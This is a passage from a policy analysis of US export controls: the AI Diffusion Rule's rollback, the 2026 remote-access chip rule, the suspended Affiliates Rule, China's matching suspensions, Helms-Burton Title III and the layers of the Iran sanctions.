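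The Diffusion Rule's text, including its licence requirement, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations while the promised replacement was delayed. The government's published agenda for spring 2025 listed a plan to "rescind portions" of the rule, a phrase that left open which portions would stay. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

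In May 2026 the delay caused a problem that probably nobody had intended. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, explains the cause. Since 17 November 2023, § 744.23 of the EAR had required sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, even if the recipient was in, say, Singapore. The Diffusion Rule covered every destination, which made a separate duty for Chinese subsidiaries abroad redundant, so for the most powerful chips BIS moved that duty into the new worldwide licence requirement in § 742.6. Then BIS announced that it would not enforce the "new compliance requirements" of the Diffusion Rule.

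The licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies dated from 2023 but now existed only in a paragraph from 2025. BIS said in the guidance that this requirement was not one of the new ones. It therefore still applied everywhere, and the promise of non-enforcement covered only other buyers. BIS was in effect enforcing one part of the paragraph and ignoring the rest.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), treated BIS's confirmation as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Others called it a loophole, and officials disputed whether there had ever been one, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported. The officials had the better legal case, since the text required a licence throughout. Their critics had a stronger case about what companies could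 reasonably have believed, because BIS had publicly disowned the only provision that contained the duty, and a seller could read the announcement in its own favour.

The number of chips that went through this gap is much less clear. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) repeated a claim that hundreds of thousands did, and suggested that the gap could explain a 366% rise in shipments of AI chips to Malaysia. But American cloud companies were also building in Malaysia then, and the national total does not separate their purchases from those of Chinese subsidiaries. Tech Times put the gap at 18 months, but twelve and a half months passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance.

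BIS said that, "until further notice", bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing advanced chips because of the guidance. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026) reads this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The assurance suggests that BIS thought some chips had gone to Chinese-owned companies without licences.

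Repealing a rule can also remove older controls that it absorbed. Deleting everything the Diffusion Rule added would have removed the 2023 duty too, unless BIS first restored the old text. The unenforced rule had become the only legal basis for that duty, which both administrations wanted.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The eventual replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

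The table shows what the rule did with the Diffusion Rule's provisions and what it put beside them.

| Removed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | Worldwide destination scope of the advanced computing FDPR (§ 734.9(h)) | Licence requirement for chips in data centres anywhere that supply a lot of compute to companies based in D:5 or Macau (§ 744.24) |
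| Control on closed model weights (ECCN 4E091) and the FDPR for weights (§ 734.9(l)) | License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| License Exceptions AIA and LPP | | Power of the Secretary of Commerce to name more countries |
| Country tiers, caps and the special status for data centre companies | | Fewer ways for some chip designers to overcome the foundry presumption |

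BIS also restored the older licence requirements for the country groups that had needed licences before 2025, according to Morrison Foerster. It may also have removed the special status for trusted data centres, which it had created in autumn 2024, some months before the Diffusion Rule split that status into two versions and attached caps. If Gayed is right that the whole framework has gone, the rules are stricter in that respect than they were just before the Diffusion Rule.

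License Exception ACM is a permission, so keeping it loosens the controls. It lets private companies outside the embargoed countries receive advanced chips to develop, make or store such products. The exception is useful mainly where a licence would otherwise be required, and Malaysia, which packages and tests a large share of the world's chips, is now on the list of five. Without the exception, a Malaysian packaging plant might have needed a licence to handle the chips it packages for others.

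BIS said it chose the five countries because of "an unacceptable risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American parent, need no licence there if the sellers report regularly to BIS. The first monthly report is due by 1 December 2026, according to Gayed. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, would have capped American cloud companies' operations abroad. An American company can now put any number of chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

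The Secretary can add to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and listed possible consequences for them, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

The **foundry presumptions** come from a different rule of the outgoing Biden administration, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. It appeared in the Federal Register one day after the Diffusion Rule. It addresses a weakness exposed by the Sophgo affair, where a foundry may not know who its chips are really for. A chip factory or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16-nanometre process or finer is an AI data centre chip, and therefore needs a licence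 for many destinations, unless the company can show otherwise. BIS (2026) explained in an April notice that there were three ways to show this. One depended on BIS having approved the chip's designer, another on BIS having approved the packaging company, and the third on the designer meeting published criteria.

The November rule closes some of these routes for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, which now include the five countries. A Singaporean start-up may therefore find it harder to get a Taiwanese foundry to make even an ordinary advanced chip. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

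The Trump administration inherited two compute rules that the Biden administration had published within a day of each other. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule but enforced, amended and tightened the other. It therefore had no general objection to rules from Biden's last week in office or to rules that bind foreign factories.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The new control in § 744.24 applies when a data centre provides a "significant" volume of compute to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP, so the more powerful the chips, the fewer it takes to reach it.

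| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 335 |

Nvidia sells its B200 generation in racks of 72, so five racks exceed the threshold. In January 2026, BIS made the H200 and the MI325X eligible for case-by-case review in sales to China, under a rule (Federal Register, 2026) that covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. One condition was that the buyer screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

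This threshold is low by the standards of the Diffusion Rule, under which one buyer in a middle-tier country could have received more than twice as much computing power every year without a licence. It is also low for training a large model from scratch. If 760 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10^26 at which the Diffusion Rule's control on weights began. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. Those chips total 32 million TPP, less than three times the threshold. BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and running one takes far fewer chips.

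Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share work as one system. The usual de minimis exemption for products with little American content does not help either, because the control applies to any foreign-made product that contains a covered US-origin chip. One large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site or social network shows each user. BIS considers them a smaller security threat.

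### Renting a computer and exporting a chip

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent the use of controlled computing hardware that it could not buy. BIS had issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud company sells a service. The customer sends in data and gets results back but receives no controlled machine or program, so the customer's location made no difference.

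The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), judges that the new rule "materially narrows" this carve-out without overturning it. Renting out a computer is still not an export, but BIS has attached the duty to the chips inside it, at two moments.

Suppose a Malaysian operator wants 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI company. A seller who knows this when it ships the chips needs a licence under § 744.24, in addition to the one that Malaysia now requires. Now suppose the operator instead bought the chips to serve Malaysian banks, and two years later the Chinese company takes over the whole contract. Although the chips haven't moved, the EAR treats a change in an item's end use or end user within one country as a transfer, and the new rule requires a licence for transfers too. The operator has to apply for it, even if it was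 not a party to the original export. If the Chinese company rents only 500 H100s, the 2009 position still holds and § 744.24 requires no licence.

Operators who were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the past legal status of such arrangements. Those assertions trouble companies that relied on the two opinions, which BIS had left in place for years.

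### Why the worldwide scope matters

A chip with minimal ties to the United States shows the practical effect of § 734.9(h) most clearly. Suppose a South Korean company designs an AI accelerator as powerful as an H100, and a Taiwanese foundry makes it with no American parts but on a production line that includes American equipment. The chip ships directly from Taiwan to the buyer.

| Buyer | On 12 January 2025 | After 19 November 2026 |
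|---|---|---|
| Mexican university | Outside US jurisdiction | Inside, no licence needed |
| Malaysian cloud company with Malaysian customers | Outside US jurisdiction | Inside, licence needed |
| Mexican data centre that will rent 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company | Outside, on the usual reading | Inside, licence needed |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Inside, licence needed | Inside, licence needed |

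The Mexican university is the clearest example of what survived the Diffusion Rule. The chip is now subject to the EAR, although the university needs no licence to buy it. If the Secretary of Commerce named Mexico, the university would need one, and BIS would not have to change the jurisdictional rule.

BIS has not said that it kept the worldwide scope for this purpose, so this is an inference. Its summary of the November rule says that the rule "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and doesn't mention the clause that BIS kept. But in the rule, BIS gave the Secretary a power to add countries and threatened countries that tolerate evasion with new licence requirements. Both measures would work badly on foreign-made chips if BIS had to claim jurisdiction over them country by country, which supports the inference.

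The surviving jurisdiction over foreign-made goods saves BIS only a little drafting, because BIS can amend its jurisdiction and its licence requirements in the same document, as it did in October 2023, and ECRA does not require it to consult the public first. The benefit is probably more diplomatic than legal. A government that names a new country under an existing power can present this as a judgement about smuggling there, without reopening the argument about its right to regulate foreign goods.

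A simpler explanation is that BIS kept the clause because the new scheme needed it from the first day, regardless of any future plans. Section 744.24 applies to data centres in every country, but an end-use control can cover only items that are subject to the EAR. Many advanced AI chips go from Taiwanese factories to their buyers without passing through the United States. Under the destination scope of 2023, BIS would have had difficulty applying the new control to a chip that went directly from Taiwan to a Mexican-owned data centre in Mexico. It would have had the same difficulty with the licence requirement for the five countries, none of which was in the older scope.

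Both explanations could be true, but only the second is close to certain, because the new rule could not control foreign-made chips without an extension of this kind.

### What the new government inherited and what it chose

All of the Diffusion Rule's text remained between May 2025 and November 2026. Since then, apparently only the worldwide FDPR scope and License Exception ACM have survived.

The scope is unlikely to have survived by oversight. The November rule deleted paragraph (l) of § 734.9, the FDPR for model weights, but left paragraph (h), a few paragraphs above, in its 2025 form.

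On 12 January 2025, the day before the scheme began, the United States claimed no authority over the Korean chip when it was going to the Mexican university, and now it does. By the definition used here this is a ratchet, and a clearer one than the Huawei rule, because a government had publicly abandoned the scheme that produced it. Compared with the Diffusion Rule, the November rule looks like a large deregulation, which is how Gayed describes it in an article that also recommends Nvidia shares. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the same rule as a tightening. Both descriptions are accurate because they use different baselines.

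Officials reused the abandoned rule's text twice. In May 2026 BIS used one of its paragraphs to enforce the duty on Chinese-owned companies. In November it based the remote-access control and the five-country requirement on the rule's jurisdiction. Neither was quite a revival, since the clause had never been enforced before.

Whether the government would have adopted a provision anyway depends on the provision. The remote-access control looks like the new government's own, although the idea is older than either scheme. BIS asked for comments on cloud access in October 2023, and the House of Representatives passed a bill to control remote access in September 2024, four months before the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration's guidance of May 2025 had also touched on the subject. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response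 to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier and returned on 23 November. The scandal could explain the timing, but it can't be the origin of a rule this long, which lawyers had been expecting for months.

The new administration also seems to have chosen the countries itself. Press reports in July 2025 described a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand alone, which the Diffusion Rule had treated as ordinary middle-tier countries, along with Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The exemption for American companies is also new, and it contradicts the policy of the Biden administration, which wanted to limit how much compute those companies put abroad.

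The worldwide scope is the one provision that was certainly inherited, and it did most to widen US jurisdiction. Without the Diffusion Rule, the remote-access control would have needed its own extension of the FDPR. It would probably have included one, given how often BIS had extended such rules since 2020, but that extension need not have gone as far. It could have covered chips going to the five countries and to any data centre that the seller knows will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. This would have reached every chip for which the new rule requires a licence, while leaving the Mexican university outside its scope. BIS had used a condition of this kind in 2023, when it extended the FDPR to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they were.

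The failed scheme most plausibly explains the part of the extraterritorial jurisdiction that goes beyond what the new controls need. That part covers sales between friendly countries with no known connection to China, for which the government now requires no licence. An agency starting from scratch would have had to justify claiming jurisdiction over these sales, but the claim was already in the regulations, and leaving it there was easier than designing something narrower.

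The alternative explanation is that the Treasury and the National Security Council wanted general authority over advanced chips and would have written the same words themselves. The best evidence for this is the Secretary's power to add countries, because a scope limited to five countries would have needed an amendment each time the Secretary added one. But the designers of that power could have written a scope that expanded automatically with the list. The evidence does not settle the matter, though inheritance seems to me the more likely explanation for the excess breadth.

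The rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies focus their comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and in early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Companies have most reason to comment on the licences they now need. The Mexican university needs no licence, so it has little reason to comment, and it may not know that it has come under US jurisdiction.

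## What does a suspended rule still do?

The Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule but never formally suspended it. In November 2025 it did formally suspend another export rule, about who owns a buyer, by publishing a stay with an end date. China suspended several of its own controls at the same time, and in November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions by two months.

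### A rule about ownership

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions on a company also covered its branches, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries unless BIS listed them by name. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, BIS complained that listed companies could create new firms to buy for them, and that finding and listing each one took up the agency's time.

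From 29 September 2025, the restrictions extended to any foreign company in which listed parties together owned at least 50%, directly or through other companies. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for sanctions.

BIS illustrated the rule with a chain of four companies. Company A is on the Entity List and needs a licence for everything subject to the EAR, which BIS will normally refuse. Company B is also listed, but on milder terms. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%. Together they hold 50%, so C is restricted too, on A's stricter terms. C owns half of Company D, so D is restricted as well. The rule does not multiply the stakes along the chain, which would put the listed companies' share of D at only a quarter.

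Suppose D is a Hungarian distributor and a local family owns the other half. On 28 September a German wholesaler could sell D American office laptops without a licence. From 29 September it generally needed one, and BIS would probably have refused the application. If A had owned 34% of C instead, the total would have been 49% and the rule would not have covered D, although BIS told exporters to treat a significant minority stake as a warning sign.

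The rule also widened the foreign direct product rules for listed companies. If A were a Huawei company with a footnote 1 designation, a Taiwanese chip with no American parts could fall under US jurisdiction when sold to D, because of a shareholder two levels above D.

Exporters had an "affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties to a sale, and BIS could penalise them even for honest mistakes. The government's consolidated list of restricted names, which companies use to screen their customers, was no longer complete. An exporter who knew that a listed company held a stake in a customer, but could not find out how large it was, had to resolve the question, find a licence exception or apply for a licence.

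### A stay with a return date

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025. *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, presents the suspension as one side of an exchange that followed the meeting. The rule had been in force for 42 days when the suspension began on 10 November. It had not yet applied in full, because a temporary 60-day licence from BIS still allowed certain transactions with affiliates.

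BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took the changes out of the EAR for a year and ordered their return on 10 November 2026, "extending indefinitely". Officials normally have to act to bring a rule into force, but these changes would return unless officials acted to stop them.

BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on 5 November, five days before the stay was due to end, and moved the end date to 10 January 2027. BIS had invited comments on the original rule, including on whether the threshold should be lower than 50%, but did not respond to them in either the suspension or the extension. It said it would consider them in a later rulemaking. If the stay runs out without further action, the rule will return as BIS first wrote it.

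### China's matching suspensions

In October 2025 China greatly widened its controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic components, and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. It paused them for a year after Busan and has now extended the pause, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Some of the measures were extraterritorial. One notice required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, far below the usual American threshold of 25%.

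The table shows the main export measures that the two governments have suspended.

| Suspended measure | Suspension runs to | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | 10 January 2027 | Restrictions on the listed companies themselves |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, superhard materials and batteries | 10 January 2027 | Separate Chinese controls on minerals and technology |
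| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | 10 January 2027 | Exporters must apply for licences |
| China's restrictions on trade with 11 other US entities | 10 January 2027 | Chinese companies may apply for approval to trade |
| China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 27 January 2027 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users |

Exporters may still need a licence after China suspends an export control. China put the 16 US entities on its control list in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that sellers must still apply to the Commerce Ministry, which will grant licences to those that meet its requirements. China also suspended the second clause of a 2024 notice, which banned exports of gallium and related materials, but the first clause, on military users, remained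 in force (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, Global Times, 2026).

The meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 changed little. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The January deadline came from earlier talks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced it on 23 September. BIS's remote-access rule took effect on the day of the meeting, so American controls on compute became stricter while the ownership rule stayed suspended. Five days later China extended its suspension on gallium and related materials, but only for two months, like the other suspensions, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi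 signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

### A concession that can be made twice

A government can offer to repeal a rule only once, but it can offer to extend a suspension each time the end date approaches. The United States used suspension of the Affiliates Rule as a concession in 2025 and again in 2026, and could do so a third time in January. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Bessent saying in September that the two sides had met "to see if we could do a bigger deal". Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, quotes Chinese experts who welcomed the extensions and urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. China's own suspensions give it the same kind of leverage.

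BIS justified the rule in September 2025 by concluding, after consulting four other departments, that the old standard did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later it restored that standard, which by January will have been back in force for fourteen months. Listed companies can again buy through subsidiaries that BIS has not listed. The government may have thought the supply of rare earths was worth that risk, or it may never have considered the risk as serious as BIS suggested.

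### Did companies keep checking?

Companies probably continued to screen their customers' owners during the stay, but the evidence is indirect. No survey of what they did seems to exist, and a company that checks ownership and then makes the sale leaves no public record.

When BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, it argued that companies should already be analyzing ownership for sanctions, and that many screening vendors offered this service. The stay left the Treasury's rule in place, so a company that followed that rule before September 2025 had to keep doing so. Its screening during the stay is therefore weak evidence of the Affiliates Rule's effect, although adding the names on the Entity List to an ownership search costs much less than starting one.

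The return date gave companies another reason to check a buyer's owners. Suppose a manufacturer agreed in September 2026 to deliver machines to the Hungarian distributor the following February. Whether it needs a licence depends on the rules in force when the machines ship, so a careful manufacturer would have checked the distributor's owners before signing. A company that sold from stock and delivered within a week had much less reason to check.

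BIS estimated that the one-year stay would reduce licence applications by 245. That is few compared with the number of ownership checks, since most checks find nothing and lead to no application. The figure is also only a forecast, and companies may have stopped applying for licences but continued their checks.

### The Nexperia case

Nexperia is a Dutch company that mass-produces simple chips, many of them for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, has been on the Entity List since December 2024. Nexperia was not listed, but the Affiliates Rule applied to it from the rule's first day because Wingtech owned all of it.

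One day later, on 30 September 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which allowed the minister to block company decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity in Europe. The minister's stated reason was that the chief executive was improperly moving capacity to another company he owned. On 4 October China prohibited Nexperia's Chinese operation and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts, which alarmed European carmakers. On 7 October the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator.

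These dates come mostly from Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). They suggest that the Dutch order was a response to the American rule, and the court's October judgment partly supports this. According to the judgment, US officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption from the Entity List. The Dutch government has denied acting under American pressure and says the problem was how the chief executive was running the company. Wingtech blames geopolitics. Dutch officials therefore knew what the United States wanted more than three months before the minister acted, but the judgment doesn't show that this was the minister's reason.

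The case continued after both governments had suspended their measures. BIS stayed the Affiliates Rule on 10 November, and later that month the Dutch minister suspended the order, citing progress in talks with China. But the court's measures were separate from the minister's order, so Wingtech did not regain control. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia. Morrison Foerster links the investigation to Wingtech's place on the Entity List and the possibility of US controls applying to Nexperia itself. The Affiliates Rule had been suspended for three months by then, so any risk it posed to Nexperia was that it would come back into force.

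In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its senior executives in a Chinese court for about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). The suit relies on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them. Wingtech wants the defendants to help end both the Dutch court proceedings and the minister's order, or else transfer all of Nexperia's shares back to it. The minister had suspended the order six months earlier, but Wingtech evidently still thought it worth going to court to end it.

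### Twenty-three years of suspension

The US government suspended Title III of the Helms-Burton Act, a 1996 law on Cuba, for much longer. After the 1959 revolution, the Cuban government seized property from Americans and from Cubans who later became Americans. Title III lets US nationals who own claims to this property sue anyone who knowingly "traffics" in it, which includes buying it, managing it or profiting from its use. A Spanish company could therefore be sued in Miami over a hotel it runs in Havana. Damages can be three times the value of the property, with interest.

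Canada and the European Union objected strongly, and President Clinton used a power in the act to suspend the right to sue under Title III for six months at a time. In 1997 the EU paused a complaint at the World Trade Organization, partly because it expected the suspensions to continue. Every president renewed them until the Trump administration allowed lawsuits from 2 May 2019, as it increased pressure on Cuba over its support for the Venezuelan government. This required no new vote in Congress, even though the right had been suspended for 23 years.

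Clinton had suspended only the right to sue. Title III took effect in August 1996, so companies could become liable for what they did in Cuba while nobody could sue them for it. Clinton's announcement warned them of this.

From 2016 the Obama administration's policy allowed Carnival, Royal Caribbean, Norwegian and MSC to sail to Cuba. The cruise lines used docks in Havana that an American company, Havana Docks, had run before Cuba seized them in 1960. Havana Docks sued in 2019, and in 2022 a federal judge in Miami ordered the four lines to pay about $110 million each. The original claim was about $9 million, before interest and tripling. The judge found that the passengers had gone as tourists, and so rejected the defence that the voyages were lawful travel.

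An appeals court overturned most of this in 2024. Havana Docks had held only a right to operate the docks, which would have ended in 2004, long before the first of these voyages. In February 2026, the Supreme Court heard arguments in that case and in one ExxonMobil brought over a refinery and service stations that Cuba seized in 1960. The question in the Exxon case was whether Title III by itself removes the immunity that normally protects foreign state companies from suits in American courts.

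Many claimants also lost their rights because of the long suspension. The act excludes people who acquired their claims after 12 March 1996, and many of the original owners died during the 23-year suspension. Javier Garcia-Bengochea, who inherited a claim to docks in Santiago de Cuba in 2000, lost a case against Carnival for this reason. Foreign companies have often avoided judgment because American courts lacked jurisdiction over them, as the Canadian mining company Teck did in 2022.

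So far, companies with large American businesses have faced the most serious judgments, even though the objections in 1996 came from the governments of foreign companies.

### When suspension has been the better choice

Suspending Title III was the better choice in 1996 because the president could not repeal an act of Congress. The only alternatives were to allow the lawsuits or persuade Congress to change the law. For more than two decades, the suspensions spared allied companies from those lawsuits and avoided a trade dispute. Much of the later harm came from a narrower decision to let liability build up during the suspensions. The US waivers of Iran sanctions from 2016 also left the statutes in force, for a similar reason.

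The choice between suspension and repeal was closer for the Affiliates Rule. China had paused its rare earth controls without repealing them, so the United States would have given up more than it received by repealing the rule. Repeal would have made little practical difference, because BIS could have reissued the rule within weeks. But a reissued rule would have looked like a new escalation, while the suspended rule would return on a date both governments knew in advance.

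Suspension is a poor choice for a government that has decided a rule was a mistake, because companies must still prepare for the rule's return. Even so, a formal stay of the AI Diffusion Rule would have been better than the announcement BIS made in May 2025. To write a stay, BIS has to identify the amendments it is suspending. It might then have noticed that the older duty on Chinese-owned companies abroad existed only in the new text, a year before it had to explain this to exporters.

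## What remained after the Iran sanctions were lifted in 2016?

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the largest test of relieving sanctions by suspending them. In January 2016, in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, the United States stopped applying most of the sanctions it had threatened against foreign companies that traded with Iran, but Congress repealed none of the underlying laws. In 2018 a new president left the agreement, and all of the sanctions were back in force within six months.

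### What a bank stands to lose

Suppose an Austrian bank handles payments for an Iranian state company that buys pumps in Germany. The payments go from Vienna to Frankfurt in euros, and no American person, part or dollar is involved. The client brings the bank perhaps €500,000 a year in fees. The bank also has a correspondent account in New York, which it uses to make dollar payments for all its other customers.

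If an Austrian bank serves an Iranian company on certain Treasury blacklists, a 2010 US law directs the Treasury to make the New York bank that holds the Austrian bank's dollar account close or restrict it. The order binds only the New York bank. The Austrian bank has broken no American law and owes no fine, but without dollars it would lose far more business than the Iranian client brings, so it drops the client. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these measures.

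A primary sanction would apply to the same bank only if the payment involved the United States. If the Iranian company had paid in dollars, the money would normally have passed through New York, and the Austrian bank would have involved an American bank in a forbidden transaction. The Congressional Research Service report *Iran Sanctions* (2022) lists settlements with European institutions over such transactions from 2004 onwards. The largest was with the French bank BNP Paribas, which forfeited about $9 billion in 2014 over dealings with Iran, Sudan and Cuba.

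A company that ignores the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), as Seagate did, has broken US law. Secondary sanctions don't extend US jurisdiction to foreign goods, such as pumps, or to payments in euros. A manufacturer could in principle escape the FDPR by replacing its American equipment, but a bank can escape secondary sanctions only by doing without dollars.

The Treasury has rarely had to carry out the threat. In July 2012 it cut off the Bank of Kunlun in China and the Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq, and it restored Elaf's access ten months later, after the bank reduced its Iranian business. Most banks gave up Iranian business without being cut off. By early 2013 Treasury officials had persuaded at least 80 banks to stop handling Iranian transactions.

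### The layers

The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, later renamed the Iran Sanctions Act, was the first major US law to threaten foreign companies over Iran. It required the president to penalise companies that invested more than a set amount, soon $20 million a year, in Iranian oil and gas. Presidents were reluctant to use it against allies, and in 1998 the Clinton administration waived it for the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners. Congress made the law harsher by increasing the number of penalties a president had to choose, from two of six at first to three of nine after 2006 and five of twelve after 2010.

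From 2010 Congress concentrated on banks. Under the defence act for 2012, any foreign bank that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected the payments for Iranian oil, risked US sanctions. A bank was exempt if its own country kept cutting its purchases of that oil, and twenty buyers, including China, qualified for this exemption in 2012. Iran's oil sales fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million by 2014.

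The table gives the main layers and what the nuclear agreement did to each, as the Congressional Research Service records it.

| Layer | Whom it threatened or bound | Treatment from January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| US trade ban, 1995 | Americans, and from 2012 foreign companies they control | Left, with exceptions for airliners, carpets, some foods and foreign subsidiaries |
| Iran Sanctions Act, 1996 | Investors in Iranian oil and gas, later also sellers of petrol and equipment | Waived, except the parts on weapons and uranium |
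| Executive Orders 13224 (2001) and 13382 (2005) | Supporters of terrorism and weapons programmes | Left, with some Iranian names removed |
| Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA), 2010 | Banks dealing with Iranian parties listed under those two orders | Bank provision left, but the Treasury took most Iranian banks off the lists |
| Defence act for 2012, section 1245 | Banks dealing with Iran's central bank | Waived |
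| Iran Threat Reduction and Syria Human Rights Act, 2012 | Tanker owners, insurers, buyers of Iranian government bonds | Economic parts waived, human rights parts left |
| Executive orders of 2011 to 2013 | Buyers of Iranian oil, suppliers of its oil and car industries | Revoked, apart from provisions on human rights |
| Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act, signed January 2013 | Suppliers of shipping, energy, metals and insurance | Main economic sections waived |

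Only the executive orders, which a president can issue and revoke alone, were revoked. The statutes remained, and their termination clauses set much stricter conditions than the nuclear agreement did. To end CISADA and several later acts, the president must certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism and has dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its ballistic missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026). The agreement dealt only with the nuclear programme, so Iran could have complied fully without meeting these conditions. Congress could have repealed the statutes instead, but majorities in both houses opposed the agreement. The negotiators postponed the problem by agreeing that the administration of the day would ask Congress, by October 2023, to lift the sanctions, which Congress could refuse to do.

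Until then, relief depended on waivers that the government had to renew, every 120 days for the defence act and every six months for the Iran Sanctions Act. A company that signed a ten-year contract in Iran therefore depended on a decision the government had to repeat about every four months. Congress also did not regard the matter as closed. In December 2016, with the waivers in force and Iran complying, it extended the Iran Sanctions Act unchanged for ten years.

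### Oil came back faster than the banks

Buyers of Iranian oil returned quickly, and by May 2018 Iran was selling about 2.45 million barrels a day, almost as much as in 2011. European purchases rose from almost nothing to more than 500,000 barrels a day. Total took on a gas project worth nearly $5 billion, Renault and Citroën planned to invest $1 billion in Iranian car production, and the Swedish truck maker Scania began setting up a bus factory. The economy grew by about 7% a year.

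Large international banks mostly stayed out of Iran, although the American government now wanted them to return. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to reassure them. The same week HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the bank had no intention of doing new business involving Iran. Levey had earlier run the Treasury campaign that persuaded banks to leave. Some smaller banks did return, including Oberbank of Austria and Banque Wormser Frères of France.

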